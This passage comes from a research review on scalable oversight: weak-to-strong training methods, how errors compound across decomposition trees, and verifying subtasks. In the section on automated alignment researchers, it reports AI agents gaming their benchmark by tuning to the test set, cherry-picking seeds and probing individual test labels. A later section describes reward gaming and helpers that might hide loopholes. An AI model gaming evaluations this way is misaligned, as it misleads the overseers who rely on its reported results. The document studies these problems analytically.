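When there are only two possible answers, rounding is easy and the expected share of each is known. But a written proof or summary could be any of an enormous number of texts, so there is no natural way to round it to 0 or 1 or to say how often each text should occur. Burns and colleagues call the balancing step practical only when there are few classes. Using the student's most likely text as its rounded answer would not help much, because two correct proofs in different words would count as a disagreement.

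They also tried a simpler loss that multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the report above, "sound" gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and "unsound" gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the target for "sound" is about 0.63. This calculation doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so the loss might extend to generated text. In early tests it beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss.

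In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) avoided the problem in mathematics by comparing only final answers. The supervisor answered each maths question, and so did the untrained student, after seeing a few of the supervisor's solutions as examples. The researchers then trained the student only on questions where the two answers matched. With a two-billion-parameter supervisor and a seventy-billion-parameter student, this method raised the student's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to 27 points above its score with plain fine-tuning.

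A second stage trains the improved student on its disagreements with the supervisor. The student solves each problem several times, and its most frequent answer counts as correct if it appears often enough. If the supervisor's solution reaches a different answer, the student learns to prefer its own solution. In one example, the supervisor overlooks the word "twice" and gets 15 instead of 25. Training on these pairs of solutions added another 8.5 points.

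Neither stage uses the supervisor's confidence, so a confident mistake is removed if the student reaches a different answer. Two solvers are also much less likely to agree by chance on a wrong number than on a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. But if both misread a problem in the same way, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable than it is.

### Reversing the divergence

The confidence loss changes the target. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, left the target alone and changed how training measures the student's distance from it. With w for the supervisor's probabilities and s for the student's, the two versions of KL divergence are

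forward: sum of w × log(w / s)

reverse: sum of s × log(s / w)

Standard training in effect minimizes the forward version, which heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to an answer the supervisor considers possible. The student therefore has to reproduce the supervisor's slight doubts as well as its confident answers. The reverse version heavily penalizes a student for favouring an answer the supervisor has almost ruled out. The student can then ignore the supervisor's doubts with a smaller penalty, but it incurs a large one for contradicting a confident answer.

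For the same report, the student gives 0.8 and the weak label is 0.3. The pull towards the supervisor, measured as the gradient on the student's log-odds, is 0.50 with the forward divergence and 0.36 with the reverse. If the supervisor is nearly certain and the label is 0.01, the forward pull is 0.79 and the reverse pull is 0.96. Reversing the divergence therefore reduces the influence of uncertain labels but increases that of confident ones. This makes it poorly suited to correcting the reviewer's habit, and Yao and colleagues warn that it may amplify biases in the weak model's predictions.

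They also prove a version of the misfit inequality for the reverse divergence, again for a convex set of functions that contains the true function. With either divergence, a student flexible enough to fit every label would still copy its supervisor perfectly.

The experiments used small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 4,000 weak labels per dataset, to predict which responses people found more helpful or more harmless. In all 12 GPT-2 comparisons, the student trained with the reverse divergence was more accurate than the one trained with the forward divergence. It matched or beat its supervisor in 10 of the 12, so the guarantee did not always hold for real models. A reversed loss with the confidence term also beat the standard loss with the same term, though the term itself brought only a modest gain at this scale.

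### Choosing which labels to use

Another approach is to discard bad labels without changing the loss, for example by keeping only the labels the supervisor is most confident in. Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and was no longer useful at 70% to 80%. The method also keeps the mistakes the supervisor is most confident in.

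Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead train the student to predict the probability that it will answer a question correctly, using its results on a separate dataset with known answers. On a new task, they replace the weak label with the student's own answer wherever this probability is above 0.8. They keep the other weak labels but smooth them lightly, giving 90% weight to the original label and 10% to the labels of similar questions.

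They compared this with the confidence loss and reverse KL on three datasets, covering science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading (CosmosQA). The student had 14 billion parameters. One supervisor was GPT-2, and the other was a stronger model with 1.8 billion parameters, Qwen-1.8B. The figures are PGR:

| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective labels |
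|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six settings and made no real difference in a fifth. In the sixth, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor (62.2% against 64.9%), possibly because of entrenched mistakes. Reverse KL gave smaller gains on SciQ but never did worse than plain fine-tuning.

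Selective labelling ranked first in every comparison, but it used correct answers to train its knowledge score, and the other methods did not have these answers. Lang and colleagues included a variant that trains on those answers without using the score to select labels. With the stronger supervisor, this variant reached a PGR of 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning on SciQ and BoolQ was therefore possible without selecting labels.

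The method ignores how sure the supervisor is, so it can overrule a confident systematic error, but only where its score identifies which questions the student can answer correctly. Lang and colleagues measured how well the score separates questions the student gets right from those it gets wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score trained on school science questions reached 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on the two reading datasets, but only 0.48 on GSM8K. The score may be unreliable on hard tasks, where supervision is most likely to be wrong.

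### Reading the supervisor's hidden states

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) directly estimates whether each weak label is right. A small neural network takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of its answer and outputs a trust score. The network learns from a dataset with known answers, then scores labels on a different dataset of the same format. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

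A model's activations may contain signs of a mistake even when its output sounds certain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier work in which selecting labels by stated or measured confidence gave high trust to confident errors. Their own results are consistent with this. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter student reached 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 75.1% with the labels its supervisor was most confident in, 80.9% with the most trusted labels, and 81.2% with correct ones. The advantage of selecting by trust rather than confidence was smaller for other students, and the experiment did not count confident errors separately.

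They call results like this near-lossless, but their measure starts from the untrained student's score, while PGR starts from the supervisor's. This makes a large difference when the student is already far better than its supervisor. One 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% before training, while its supervisor scored 52.6%. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 86.0%, compared with 87.1% for trusted labels and 87.0% for correct labels. Its PGR would have been 0.97 even with the random selection.

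In chess, the same student did better with trusted labels (44.1%) than with an equal number of correct ones (39.9%), mostly because of which puzzles the method selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, accuracy was almost unchanged at 43.6%. Some of the supervisor's moves that were counted as wrong were also good, since a puzzle can have more than one winning move. But a 13-billion-parameter student from another model family did worse with trusted labels (41.5%) than with correct ones (54.5%).

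Of the selection methods, this is the most direct attempt to catch confident errors, but it works only when the supervisor is a model, because it reads the activations in the supervisor's last layer. Even then, if the model makes a mistake in exactly the way it gives right answers, its activations may not reveal the mistake. The network also needs correct labels to train on. If it were trained on the reviewer's verdicts instead, it would learn to treat the reviewer's habitual mistakes as correct. The network did not transfer well between task formats, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

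Another drawback of filtering is that it removes whole kinds of items along with their mistakes. The trusted chess puzzles were easier than average, and in one calibration test, keeping the error rate below 10% meant keeping only 16% of the labels. The student must then generalize from easy items to harder ones, and correct labels do not guarantee that it can. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models did well on the test set overall, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as, or slightly worse than, models with no fine-tuning.

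### Critiques in place of labels

All these methods start with a supervisor's verdict, but *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only a supervisor's comment. A weak critic might point out a missing condition or suggest checking a boundary case, even if it can't solve the problem itself. The student then decides how to respond.

Their training method, on-policy critique distillation, repeats the following steps:

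1. The student answers a question several times, and the weak model comments on each answer.
2. The student revises each answer in light of the comment.
3. A filter keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment was relevant and useful.
4. For each comment that passes, the student's next-word predictions with the comment in the prompt become the target for its predictions without it.

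The student therefore learns to behave as though it had already received the comment. The weak model's own answers are never used as training targets, so the student doesn't learn to copy them.

Average accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 61.6% to 68.7% at the best point in training and was still 68.7% at the end. On 121 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the last round. Jin and colleagues identified the best points using the same questions on which they report results, so the science result is weak evidence of a lasting gain.

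They also tested critiques without any training. With 16 attempts per question, the strong model solved 83.8% of science questions at least once on its own and 90.4% with critiques. It solved 83.3% when they deliberately reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find one. On IFEval, the three figures were 77.8%, 90.8% and 88.0%. Even the harmful critiques beat no critique on IFEval, which suggests that much of the gain there came from the chance to revise.

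A critic with a blind spot will often fail to mention a problem, which does less damage than a wrong label. A confident bias is more dangerous. The filter can remove the resulting misleading comments only on questions whose correct answers the developer already has, and it might let through biased comments that don't make the answer wrong. For example, if the critic always asks for more references and the revised report is correct, the comment could pass both checks and the student would learn to pad its reference lists.

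### Telling the student about the supervisor

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method aimed specifically at systematic errors. The developer adds a description of the evaluator to the training examples, including how its feedback goes wrong. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. For example, the organization might train its student on verdicts labeled as coming from "a reviewer who passes any report with a long reference list" and later ask for the verdict of a reviewer who checks everything.

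If this works, the student attributes the habit to the reviewer rather than the task, and confidence makes no difference. But the developer can only describe a habit they know about, and a weak supervisor's biases are usually unknown. The student also never receives feedback from the ideal evaluator, so its behaviour under that description is an extrapolation.

### AI agents search for a method

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of giving the whole problem to AI agents. Wen and colleagues set up nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's language models, and gave each a vague starting direction, a place to run experiments and a forum for sharing findings. The agents had to raise PGR on a dataset of paired chat responses, in which the student picks the better response in each pair. The supervisor and student were the small Qwen models described earlier.

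Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods (not including the auxiliary confidence loss) and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000.

The strongest method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93 and made little use of the supervisor. It presents each pair of responses in both orders and looks for a direction in the student's activations that gives consistent answers whichever response comes first. It then uses the supervisor's labels to decide which end of that direction means "better". Training gives most weight to examples where the direction's answers match the supervisor's labels. Finally, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make the student's choices more confident and less dependent on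 order.

A supervisor with such a small role has few opportunities to pass on its mistakes. But a model can also apply the rule "prefer the longer response" confidently, whichever order the responses appear in, so consistency alone does not rule out a simple bias.

A method called EM posterior scored 0.78. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of item, using signals such as the supervisor's confidence, the student's preference and whether the supervisor and student agree. It then combines the weak label with the student's preference by Bayes' rule, giving the student more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. After training on these corrected labels, it updates its estimates and repeats the process.

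Several other methods did well by relying on labels that seemed regular. One, which scored 0.75, kept the half of the data whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the examples, partly by testing whether a simple classifier could predict them. Another, which scored 0.62, relied on labels that the student learned easily. A third, which scored 0.68, started with the labels the supervisor was most confident in. All three would probably favour labels that reflect the reviewer's habit, because the habit is predictable and easy to learn, and the reviewer applies it confidently. The methods' success suggests that many of the small Qwen model's mistakes looked irregular to the student, but a human supervisor's mistakes might not.

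The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring, which let them tune their methods to the test questions. Some also tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, or worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

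Transfer to new tasks is a better test. The researchers applied two of the best methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, the latter about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. Wen and colleagues think it failed because it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker for code.

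They then tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences for helpful chat responses. Accuracy improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The technical report identifies the method as EM posterior, which had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' best. The top scorer's performance at that scale is therefore still unknown.

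Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the student's part of the calculation, where the base model's preferences between responses A and B were too weak to correct many labels. They had only asked the model for a one-word choice, and suspect that letting it reason first would give a stronger signal.

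## How do small errors grow across a decomposition tree?

Splitting a verdict into smaller questions makes it depend on many answers instead of one. Leike and colleagues left open what happens to the mistakes in those answers. One agent's mistakes might cause larger mistakes in the next agent it helps to train. Or developers might be able to set up training so that small mistakes shrink from one round to the next, for instance by using several agents at once or training agents to look for errors. The next section examines these remedies.

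How errors grow matters because the argument for trusting the whole chain of agents works like a proof by induction. The user can judge the first agent's task unaided, so training should give that agent the aims the user intended. If agent A(k−1) has the right aims, the user can rely on its help in judging A(k), so A(k) should end up with the right aims too. Repeating this step covers every agent, however long the chain.

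In mathematics this works because each step passes on exactly the same statement. A claim that something is "nearly right" may weaken slightly at each step, and after twenty steps it may not mean much. Leike and colleagues therefore make the argument conditional on finding a bound on the accumulated error.

### A tree of 121 questions

Suppose the organization with the two-hundred-page research report splits "Are the conclusions sound?" into three questions, then splits each of those into three more, and so on for four rounds in all. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. Suppose also that each node's answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others.

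If each of the 121 nodes is right 99% of the time, and the root is right only when every node is right, the chance of a correct verdict is 0.99^121, or about 30%. For the root to be right 95% of the time, each node could err only about once in 2,400 questions.

That calculation assumes that any mistake in the tree makes the final verdict wrong, but in many tasks the verdict can be right despite some mistakes. It also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is false when the helpers are copies of one model. A later section covers shared errors.

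### How far an error travels

A more general rule separates the mistakes a node makes itself from the ones it receives:

error at a level = fresh error + g × error one level below

Fresh error is the chance that a node goes wrong when all the answers it received were correct. The number g measures how strongly errors pass upward. It is the sum, over the node's subtasks, of the chance that a mistake in that subtask makes the node's own answer wrong. With three subtasks, g is 3 if any mistake makes the node's answer wrong, and 0.5 if a mistake does so only one time in six.

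With 1% fresh error and five levels of nodes, the error at the root is:

- for g = 0.5, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 1.9%
- for g = 1, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 5%
- for g = 3, 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81, or 121%

The 121% is an upper bound on the failure rate. It can exceed 100% because the rule adds up the chances of separate mistakes without subtracting the cases in which several happen together. With g = 3, the sum covers all 121 nodes, and the exact failure rate is the 70% worked out above.

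The gap widens in deeper trees. When g is below 1, the error never exceeds the fresh error divided by (1 − g), which is 2% in the first case, however many levels the tree has. When g is 1, each level adds another percentage point, and when g is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The induction argument needs an error bound that stays the same from one level to the next. With g = 0.5, "the error is at most 2%" is such a bound, because 1% + 0.5 × 2% is 2% again. When g is 1 or more and there is any fresh error, no such bound exists.

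Calculations and proofs have a high g, since a total is wrong if any subtotal is wrong. Finding the longest of 81 documents by comparing them in groups of three has a g of about 1. A wrong pick from a group matters only if that group contained the longest document overall, and at most one of the three groups feeding each higher node can contain it. An overall grade that averages many separate scores has a low g, because one bad score seldom moves the average past a pass mark. Tasks also have a low g when the node above can check the original material and notice errors.

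A single tree can have a different g for each kind of mistake. Suppose the organization passes a report only if no node raises an objection. Any one of the 121 nodes can fail a sound report with a false alarm, so sound reports fail about 70% of the time. An unsound report whose only flaw is in one table can pass only if one of the five nodes on the path from that table to the root misses the flaw or drops it, which happens about 5% of the time. An organization that mainly fears approving bad work might accept this trade, though it would also reject most good work.

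### Toy problems with exact answers

Christiano and colleagues saw the slight loss of accuracy at each added level on a task with a high g. The model had to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 63 times. To apply the shuffle 2k times, the hand-written program applied it k times, then k more times starting from the first result. Both halves must be right. A shuffle never sends two items to the same place, so a wrong halfway point leads to a wrong final answer unless a second mistake cancels it. That makes g about 2, so a constant fresh error would grow 31-fold over the task's five levels.

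The losses stayed small, so the new error must have been tiny. The set-up made this possible by automatically giving the program the correct answer to any question that needed no further splitting, so there were no errors at the leaves. The program also returned a question mark when the answers it received contradicted one another. The remaining error came from the model's own imprecision, including a loss at each distillation, because the trained model was always a little less accurate than the combined system it was learning to reproduce.

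The other four tasks were tracing a variable through a list of assignments, adding up values that match a pattern, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding the label of the group a point belongs to. On all five tasks, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that splits questions, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So errors don't have to grow out of control when the splits are exact and the answers at the leaves are perfect. Neither condition holds for research reports, and Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

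### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to summarize books averaging more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The model then summarized those summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary was left, usually after three rounds of combining. Human labellers wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate, and compared pairs of the model's own summaries to train a reward model. Reading a whole book took a labeller more than 12 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

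In the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but its average was far below that of human writers. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than those for any individual subtask. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, since the score for the whole book reflects the errors made at every level.

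This explanation is almost certainly right, given how the ratings were collected. Labellers rated each subtask by comparing the summary only with the text the model had been given, which higher in the tree was itself a set of summaries. A faithful summary of a false summary could therefore get full marks, and the inherited error didn't lower any rating until a person who had read the book rated the final summary. The subtask ratings measured only fresh error, while the book ratings also covered inherited error.

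They don't give a value for g, though. A score out of 7 isn't a probability of error, and someone judging the summary of a whole book may object to things that hardly matter in the summary of a passage. For example, the book summaries often read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues got a similar result when they gave the summaries to a separate model and asked it questions about the books. Its answers scored 21.0 for overlap with the reference answers when it used the summaries from one level below the root, and 18.5 with the final summary. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the final summary is much shorter.

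### Mistakes that no node could have caught

The rule for g covers only the questions in the tree. If nobody asks how the study in a research report recruited its participants, all 121 answers can be correct and the verdict can still be wrong.

People are bad at noticing missing evidence. The research organization Ought (2020) tested this with claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert who had read the whole review made a claim about it and built a small tree of supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the tree. Under one way of combining the judgements, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

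One of Ought's claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None of them showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review described what the argument left out.

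Leike and colleagues hope to use recursion to catch omissions, by having one agent propose how to split an evaluation and another suggest what the split missed. That might work, but the second agent would have to do exactly what Ought's judges found difficult.

Splitting can also cause a mistake at a leaf. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues' model saw only a small part of the book and summarized the scene as a marriage proposal. A careful human given the same passage could have made the same mistake, so a better model at the leaf might not help. The error is also hard to notice at the node above, because a marriage proposal is plausible in a Jane Austen novel.

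Some information never reaches the tree's upper levels because each piece is too minor to report. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that slowly build resentment between characters. No chapter summary would include these details, although together they may be a main theme of the book, so the theme can be lost without an error at any node.

### Inputs that earlier nodes produced

Each node above the leaves works on what the nodes below it wrote. During training, an earlier version of the model wrote those inputs. After training, the model writes different summaries at the lower levels, so the upper levels receive inputs unlike any they trained on. Wu and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*. It affects every task above the leaves, gets worse higher in the tree and later in the book, and recurs after each round of training.

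The fresh error at a node therefore depends on the answers it receives from below, although the arithmetic treated it as constant. A node can do badly because those answers are strange, even when they are not wrong. Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect systematically, but they found that further training on the leaves alone usually improved the ratings one level up.

The shift may be one reason why training on the whole tree gave disappointing results. A model trained only on the first small branch of each book (10 to 13 leaves and the summary that combines them) did about as well on full books as one trained on every level. The last of the large models trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. One likely cause is noisier labels high in the tree. Input summaries get poorer towards the top, and labellers agreed with one another less when the inputs were less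 coherent. The mix of tasks may also have been wrong, since only about a third of the training tasks were leaves, whereas leaves make up most of a real tree.

But none of this explains why more full-tree data made the large model worse at every level, including the leaves. Wu and colleagues say they have no good explanation and cannot rule out a bug or bad luck. Their result is fair evidence that training the upper levels is difficult, but weak evidence that accumulated errors spoiled the training.

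*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduces a method in which a model handles a long input by writing code that calls the model again on parts of it. Allowing a second layer of calls lowered accuracy and made the runs much slower. In a test that required finding a number hidden in a long text, some second-layer calls returned constants from physics and mathematics that the model remembered from pretraining instead of searching the text. Another model, Kimi K2, often returned raw code where the caller needed an answer. These were long-text tasks rather than evaluations, but they show that a call deep in a tree can fail in ways the same model rarely would if a person asked it the question directly.

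### Training against a reward that contains errors

In recursive reward modelling, the tree outputs a reward that another agent is trained to maximise, so the tree's average error rate is a poor measure of the damage its errors can cause.

Suppose the assisted user wrongly gives top marks to 1% of bad reports. If an agent writes a hundred bad reports and keeps whichever scores best, it has about a 63% chance of getting top marks. Reinforcement learning does something similar over many thousands of attempts, and it then makes the agent more likely to write that kind of report again, so the agent can end up normally writing bad reports of the kind that the user rarely, but wrongly, gives top marks.

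Leike and colleagues call this *reward gaming*, and they reproduce an example from earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues. An agent learned to play an Atari game from a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues consider such loopholes possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

The usual remedy is to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that the user can spot the loophole and correct the reward model. This should work less well in a recursive scheme, because the user sees the agent's output mainly through helpers. If a helper's mistake created the loophole, the same helper is likely to hide it. This argument, which is not an experimental result, suggests that g could be much higher for a system under training than for the same system when it only answers questions.

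### Errors in splitting, solving and merging

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model (Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters) to split a problem, solve the pieces and merge the results, and measures each step separately. The simplest test was to take a certain letter from every word in a list and write the letters in order. The answer is wrong if a single letter is wrong.

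The table gives success rates for 100 problems at each length. The first three columns of figures come from runs whose prompts contained only general examples of how to split problems. The model split every list correctly in those runs. The last column comes from runs with examples of this specific task.

| Words in the list | Solving a piece | Merging | Whole problem | Whole problem, with task examples |
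|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% | 85% | 91% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% | 71% | 85% |
| 50 | 92% | 93% | 42% | 80% |
| 70 | 93% | 85% | 28% | 84% |
| 90 | 90% | 81% | 11% | 45% |

At 50 words, every kind of step succeeded more than nine times in ten, yet most of the final answers were wrong, because each problem took about 17 calls to the model and a few failures per hundred calls were enough. Merging also got harder as the lists grew, which is another way fresh error can increase towards the root. The small recovery at 70 words in the last column may have occurred because, with the task examples, the model made about 20 calls per problem at 50 words but only 9 at 70, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake.

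Having the model work through the list in one pass got worse even faster than splitting as lists grew. With general examples, splitting overtook the one-pass method somewhere between 10 and 20 words, although the one-pass method could make several attempts and choose among them. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also prove that, when no step can repair another's mistakes, splitting can help only if the chance of getting both the split and the merge right exceeds the chance of solving the whole problem directly, and each piece is easier than the whole.

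However, later steps can sometimes repair earlier mistakes. The merging prompt allowed the model to fix any errors it found in the partial answers. In one example, a bad split had produced a subproblem about reversing a list but left out the list. At the merging step, the model had the full original problem, ignored the useless partial answers and solved everything itself. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues show that such recoveries happen but don't report how often.

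This recovery was possible only because the top node had the whole problem as input and was able to solve it. A node that combines chapter summaries has no access to the novel itself. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers return to the original text when the summaries seemed confused, and thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but their models could not process enough text at once. Nodes near the root are therefore least likely to correct errors in the tasks that most need splitting.

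### Discarding the working

Recursion may also limit the spread of errors. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study models that can call themselves on a subtask in a fresh context. When the call ends, it returns only its answer, and the system deletes the reasoning behind it. Yang and colleagues argue that confusion in that reasoning therefore can't mislead the rest of the computation. They add that a model that reasons in one long text (a chain of thought) also risks propagating errors but lacks this protection, because every false start stays in its context.

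The argument holds only for mistakes that the subtask corrects or that never affect its answer. A wrong answer still passes up the tree, but without the working that might have revealed the error. Someone checking the claim "the sample was 1,400 people" would quickly find the misreading behind it if the helper's notes were attached.

Yang and colleagues compared recursive and chain-of-thought reasoning on Go, using a four-by-four board, though they did not measure containment on its own. Small models learned to decide whether a player could force a win by searching through possible moves, as an exact solver does. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced the solver's entire search 91.8% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 73.4%. On positions that needed longer searches, the figures were 38.5% and 1.0%. Containment may account for only part of the recursive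 model's lead, because that model also had far less text to attend to at any moment (at most 54 tokens, against more than 16,000). Its fall from 91.8% to 38.5% is what one would expect if small errors add up over a longer search.

The same experiment shows that a final answer can be right despite errors in the search. On the familiar positions, the chain-of-thought model gave the right final answer 96.9% of the time, but only 81.6% of its runs contained both the right answer and a valid proof of it. In about 15% of positions, it was right without a valid proof. Because the only possible answers are "win" and "lose", a faulty search often reaches the right one. Yes-or-no verdicts on research reports would probably also be right in some cases where the steps behind them were wrong. A developer who checked only the final verdicts would therefore think the tree was much sounder than it was.

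### Adding levels to human judgement

Ought's trial is one of the few that compared depths with people as the judges. It used 49 film reviews and three versions of each tree: the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the claim with subclaims that each had quotations. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.65 to 0.69 as the trees got deeper. A claim counted as true only if the judges accepted every step, so wrongly rejecting one step was enough to reject a true claim. At the greatest depth, the judges accepted 1 of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. The organization's tree has the same imbalance between the two kinds of error when any node can fail a report.

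Accuracy did not fall with depth, but the deepest trees had only about four steps on average, and the accuracy figures are not robust. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought chose how to combine their judgements after seeing the results, separately for each depth, and other reasonable choices lowered the accuracy of the deepest trees to between 0.55 and 0.67. Ought says the results do not show whether the two deeper versions really differ. The researcher Wei Dai later commented on Evans's LessWrong post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that no further updates had followed.

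A later study, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), went one level deeper. It had people answer multiple-choice questions after reading two proposed answers, two critiques of those answers, or two critiques of the critiques. Other people wrote this material in some runs, and Qwen2.5 language models wrote it in others. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer.

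| Material to judge | Unaided | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's, English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| People's, mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Smaller model's, mathematics | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Larger model's, mathematics | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Smaller model's, English | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

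Each level helped when the material came from people, but with the models' material the gains stopped at the third level and turned into small losses. The percentages imply 64 questions per test, so those losses were one, three and two questions and could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues found notable weaknesses at the higher levels when models judged other models' work.

These results are encouraging about depth, but the judges had two advantages that someone at the root of a large tree lacks. Every judge could see the original question and all the material from the levels below, and could overrule any of it. Each new level also brought fresh opinions on a question that the judge might be able to answer anyway.

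### Recursive reward modelling itself

Very little of this evidence comes from reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues used no learned reward. No model was trained on the verdicts from Ought's judges, the critique experiments or the letter puzzles, and the Go models learned from a solver's correct searches.

The work on book summaries comes closest. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries count as help for the person judging the higher-level ones, and they trained a model against learned rewards at several levels. But they rewarded each summary separately and did not vary the quality of the lower-level summaries to measure the effect on the higher ones. They did not measure g, but they observed informally that better leaf summaries led to better summaries one level up.

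A direct test would be to train the same agent several times, each time with helpers that have a different, known error rate, and compare the agent's answers with the correct ones. The induction that Leike and colleagues hoped for would have some support if one extra mistake per hundred from the helpers led to less than one extra mistake per hundred from the agent, and if this held again when that agent became the helper.

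## Can checking each subtask stop errors from compounding?

In the rule from the previous section, the error at each level of a tree is the fresh error plus g times the error one level below. *Subtask verification*, checking a node's answer before the node above uses it, can lower both the fresh error and g. But most checks work by asking again or comparing several attempts, so they work much better on mistakes that vary between attempts than on mistakes a helper makes every time.

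### Rejecting answers and asking again

The simplest check is a verifier, a person or model that reads each answer and either accepts it or asks for another. Suppose the helpers get 10% of answers wrong, and the verifier catches 80% of the wrong answers but rejects 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 855 of the 900 correct ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 2.3% of the 875 accepted answers are wrong. The other 125 questions go back to the helpers. If the new attempts are as good as the first ones, the error rate stays at 2.3% and each question takes an average of 1.14 attempts.

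A second verifier with the same success rates would reduce the errors to about 0.5% if the mistakes it missed were unrelated to the ones the first verifier missed. Running the first verifier twice would help much less, because it would probably miss the same mistakes again.

The verifier also does badly on hard questions. If the helpers get one kind of question wrong 90% of the time, the same verifier accepts 95 good answers and 180 bad ones out of every 1,000, so 65% of the accepted answers are wrong. Each time the verifier rejects an answer, the helper tries again and may make a mistake that the verifier misses.

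With 1% errors at each node of the 121-question tree, this verifier would raise the chance that every node is right from 30% to 77%. Whether it also lowers g depends on what information it has. If it compares each answer only with the answers from the nodes below, it misses inherited errors. With g at 3, the error bound still grows exponentially, but from a lower level.

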